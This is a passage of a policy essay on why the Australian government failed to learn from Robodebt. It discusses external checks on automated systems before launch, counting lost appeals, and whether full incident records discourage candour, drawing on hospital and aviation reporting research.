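The government had many records about Robodebt but failed to learn from them. One possible reason is that the commission addressed its advice on automation to the government as a whole, so no official in the health department was accountable for it. Another may be misunderstanding, as Orange City Life quotes the Ombudsman as saying that the department did not understand key components of the legal framework it had created.

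Assigning a task to one department does not guarantee that it gets done. In 2022 Parliament required the employment department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, but IDM reports that the department had not done so more than three years later. Someone outside the department has to check, preferably before a new system starts. The government could refuse to approve an automated system until its owner shows how the system meets each relevant recommendation made after earlier failures. This would delay some useful systems, but publishing an explanation is much easier before launch than after thousands of people have received decisions.

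Agencies can also learn from the cases they lose or abandon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) calls on agencies to track how often tribunals overturn their decisions and how often cases are settled or withdrawn. During Robodebt, the department avoided a wider ruling by recalculating debts one at a time for people who won their appeals. A running count of these cases would have made the pattern much harder to miss.

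### Do full records discourage candour?

A detailed record of an error can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit over it. An organisation that expects lawsuits may tell its staff to write less, discuss problems only by phone, or leave reports in draft. On this view, requiring more detailed records would lead organisations to record less.

Research on hospitals gives this objection some support. Health Quality Ontario, a Canadian health agency, lists fear of blame and legal penalties among the common barriers to reporting. Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of the effects of reporting, and more than half mention the need for less punitive reporting, the benefits of confidentiality or the absence of a culture of blame.

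Organisations usually respond with confidential reporting, because people have less reason to hide a mistake if they can describe it without being punished. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found that English hospital trusts that encouraged reporting, kept it confidential and told staff what happened next had significantly more reports. Trusts had significantly fewer if staff thought they punished people for reporting. This is a correlation, and well-managed hospitals may do many things that encourage people to speak up. But it is consistent with American aviation, where people have voluntarily reported their own mistakes for decades.

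Confidentiality only partly answers the objection, because it protects the person who reports an error but not the organisation, which can still be sued. An agency could also ask for legal protection that keeps its incident reports out of court. That might make its managers more candid, but it could also deprive the people it has harmed of their best evidence. Robodebt ended after lawsuits succeeded where years of complaints had failed, so it would be dangerous to keep all incident reports out of court, even if the reports became fuller as a result.

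Different records can have different levels of protection. A claimant should be able to see the log of the decision in her case, since she needs it to appeal, and the public should be able to see whether an agency has carried out the recommendations it accepted. The name of an employee who reports an error can stay secret, as can her private opinion of her colleagues. But in a team of three, the manager may guess who wrote the report, so the law also has to forbid punishing her for it.
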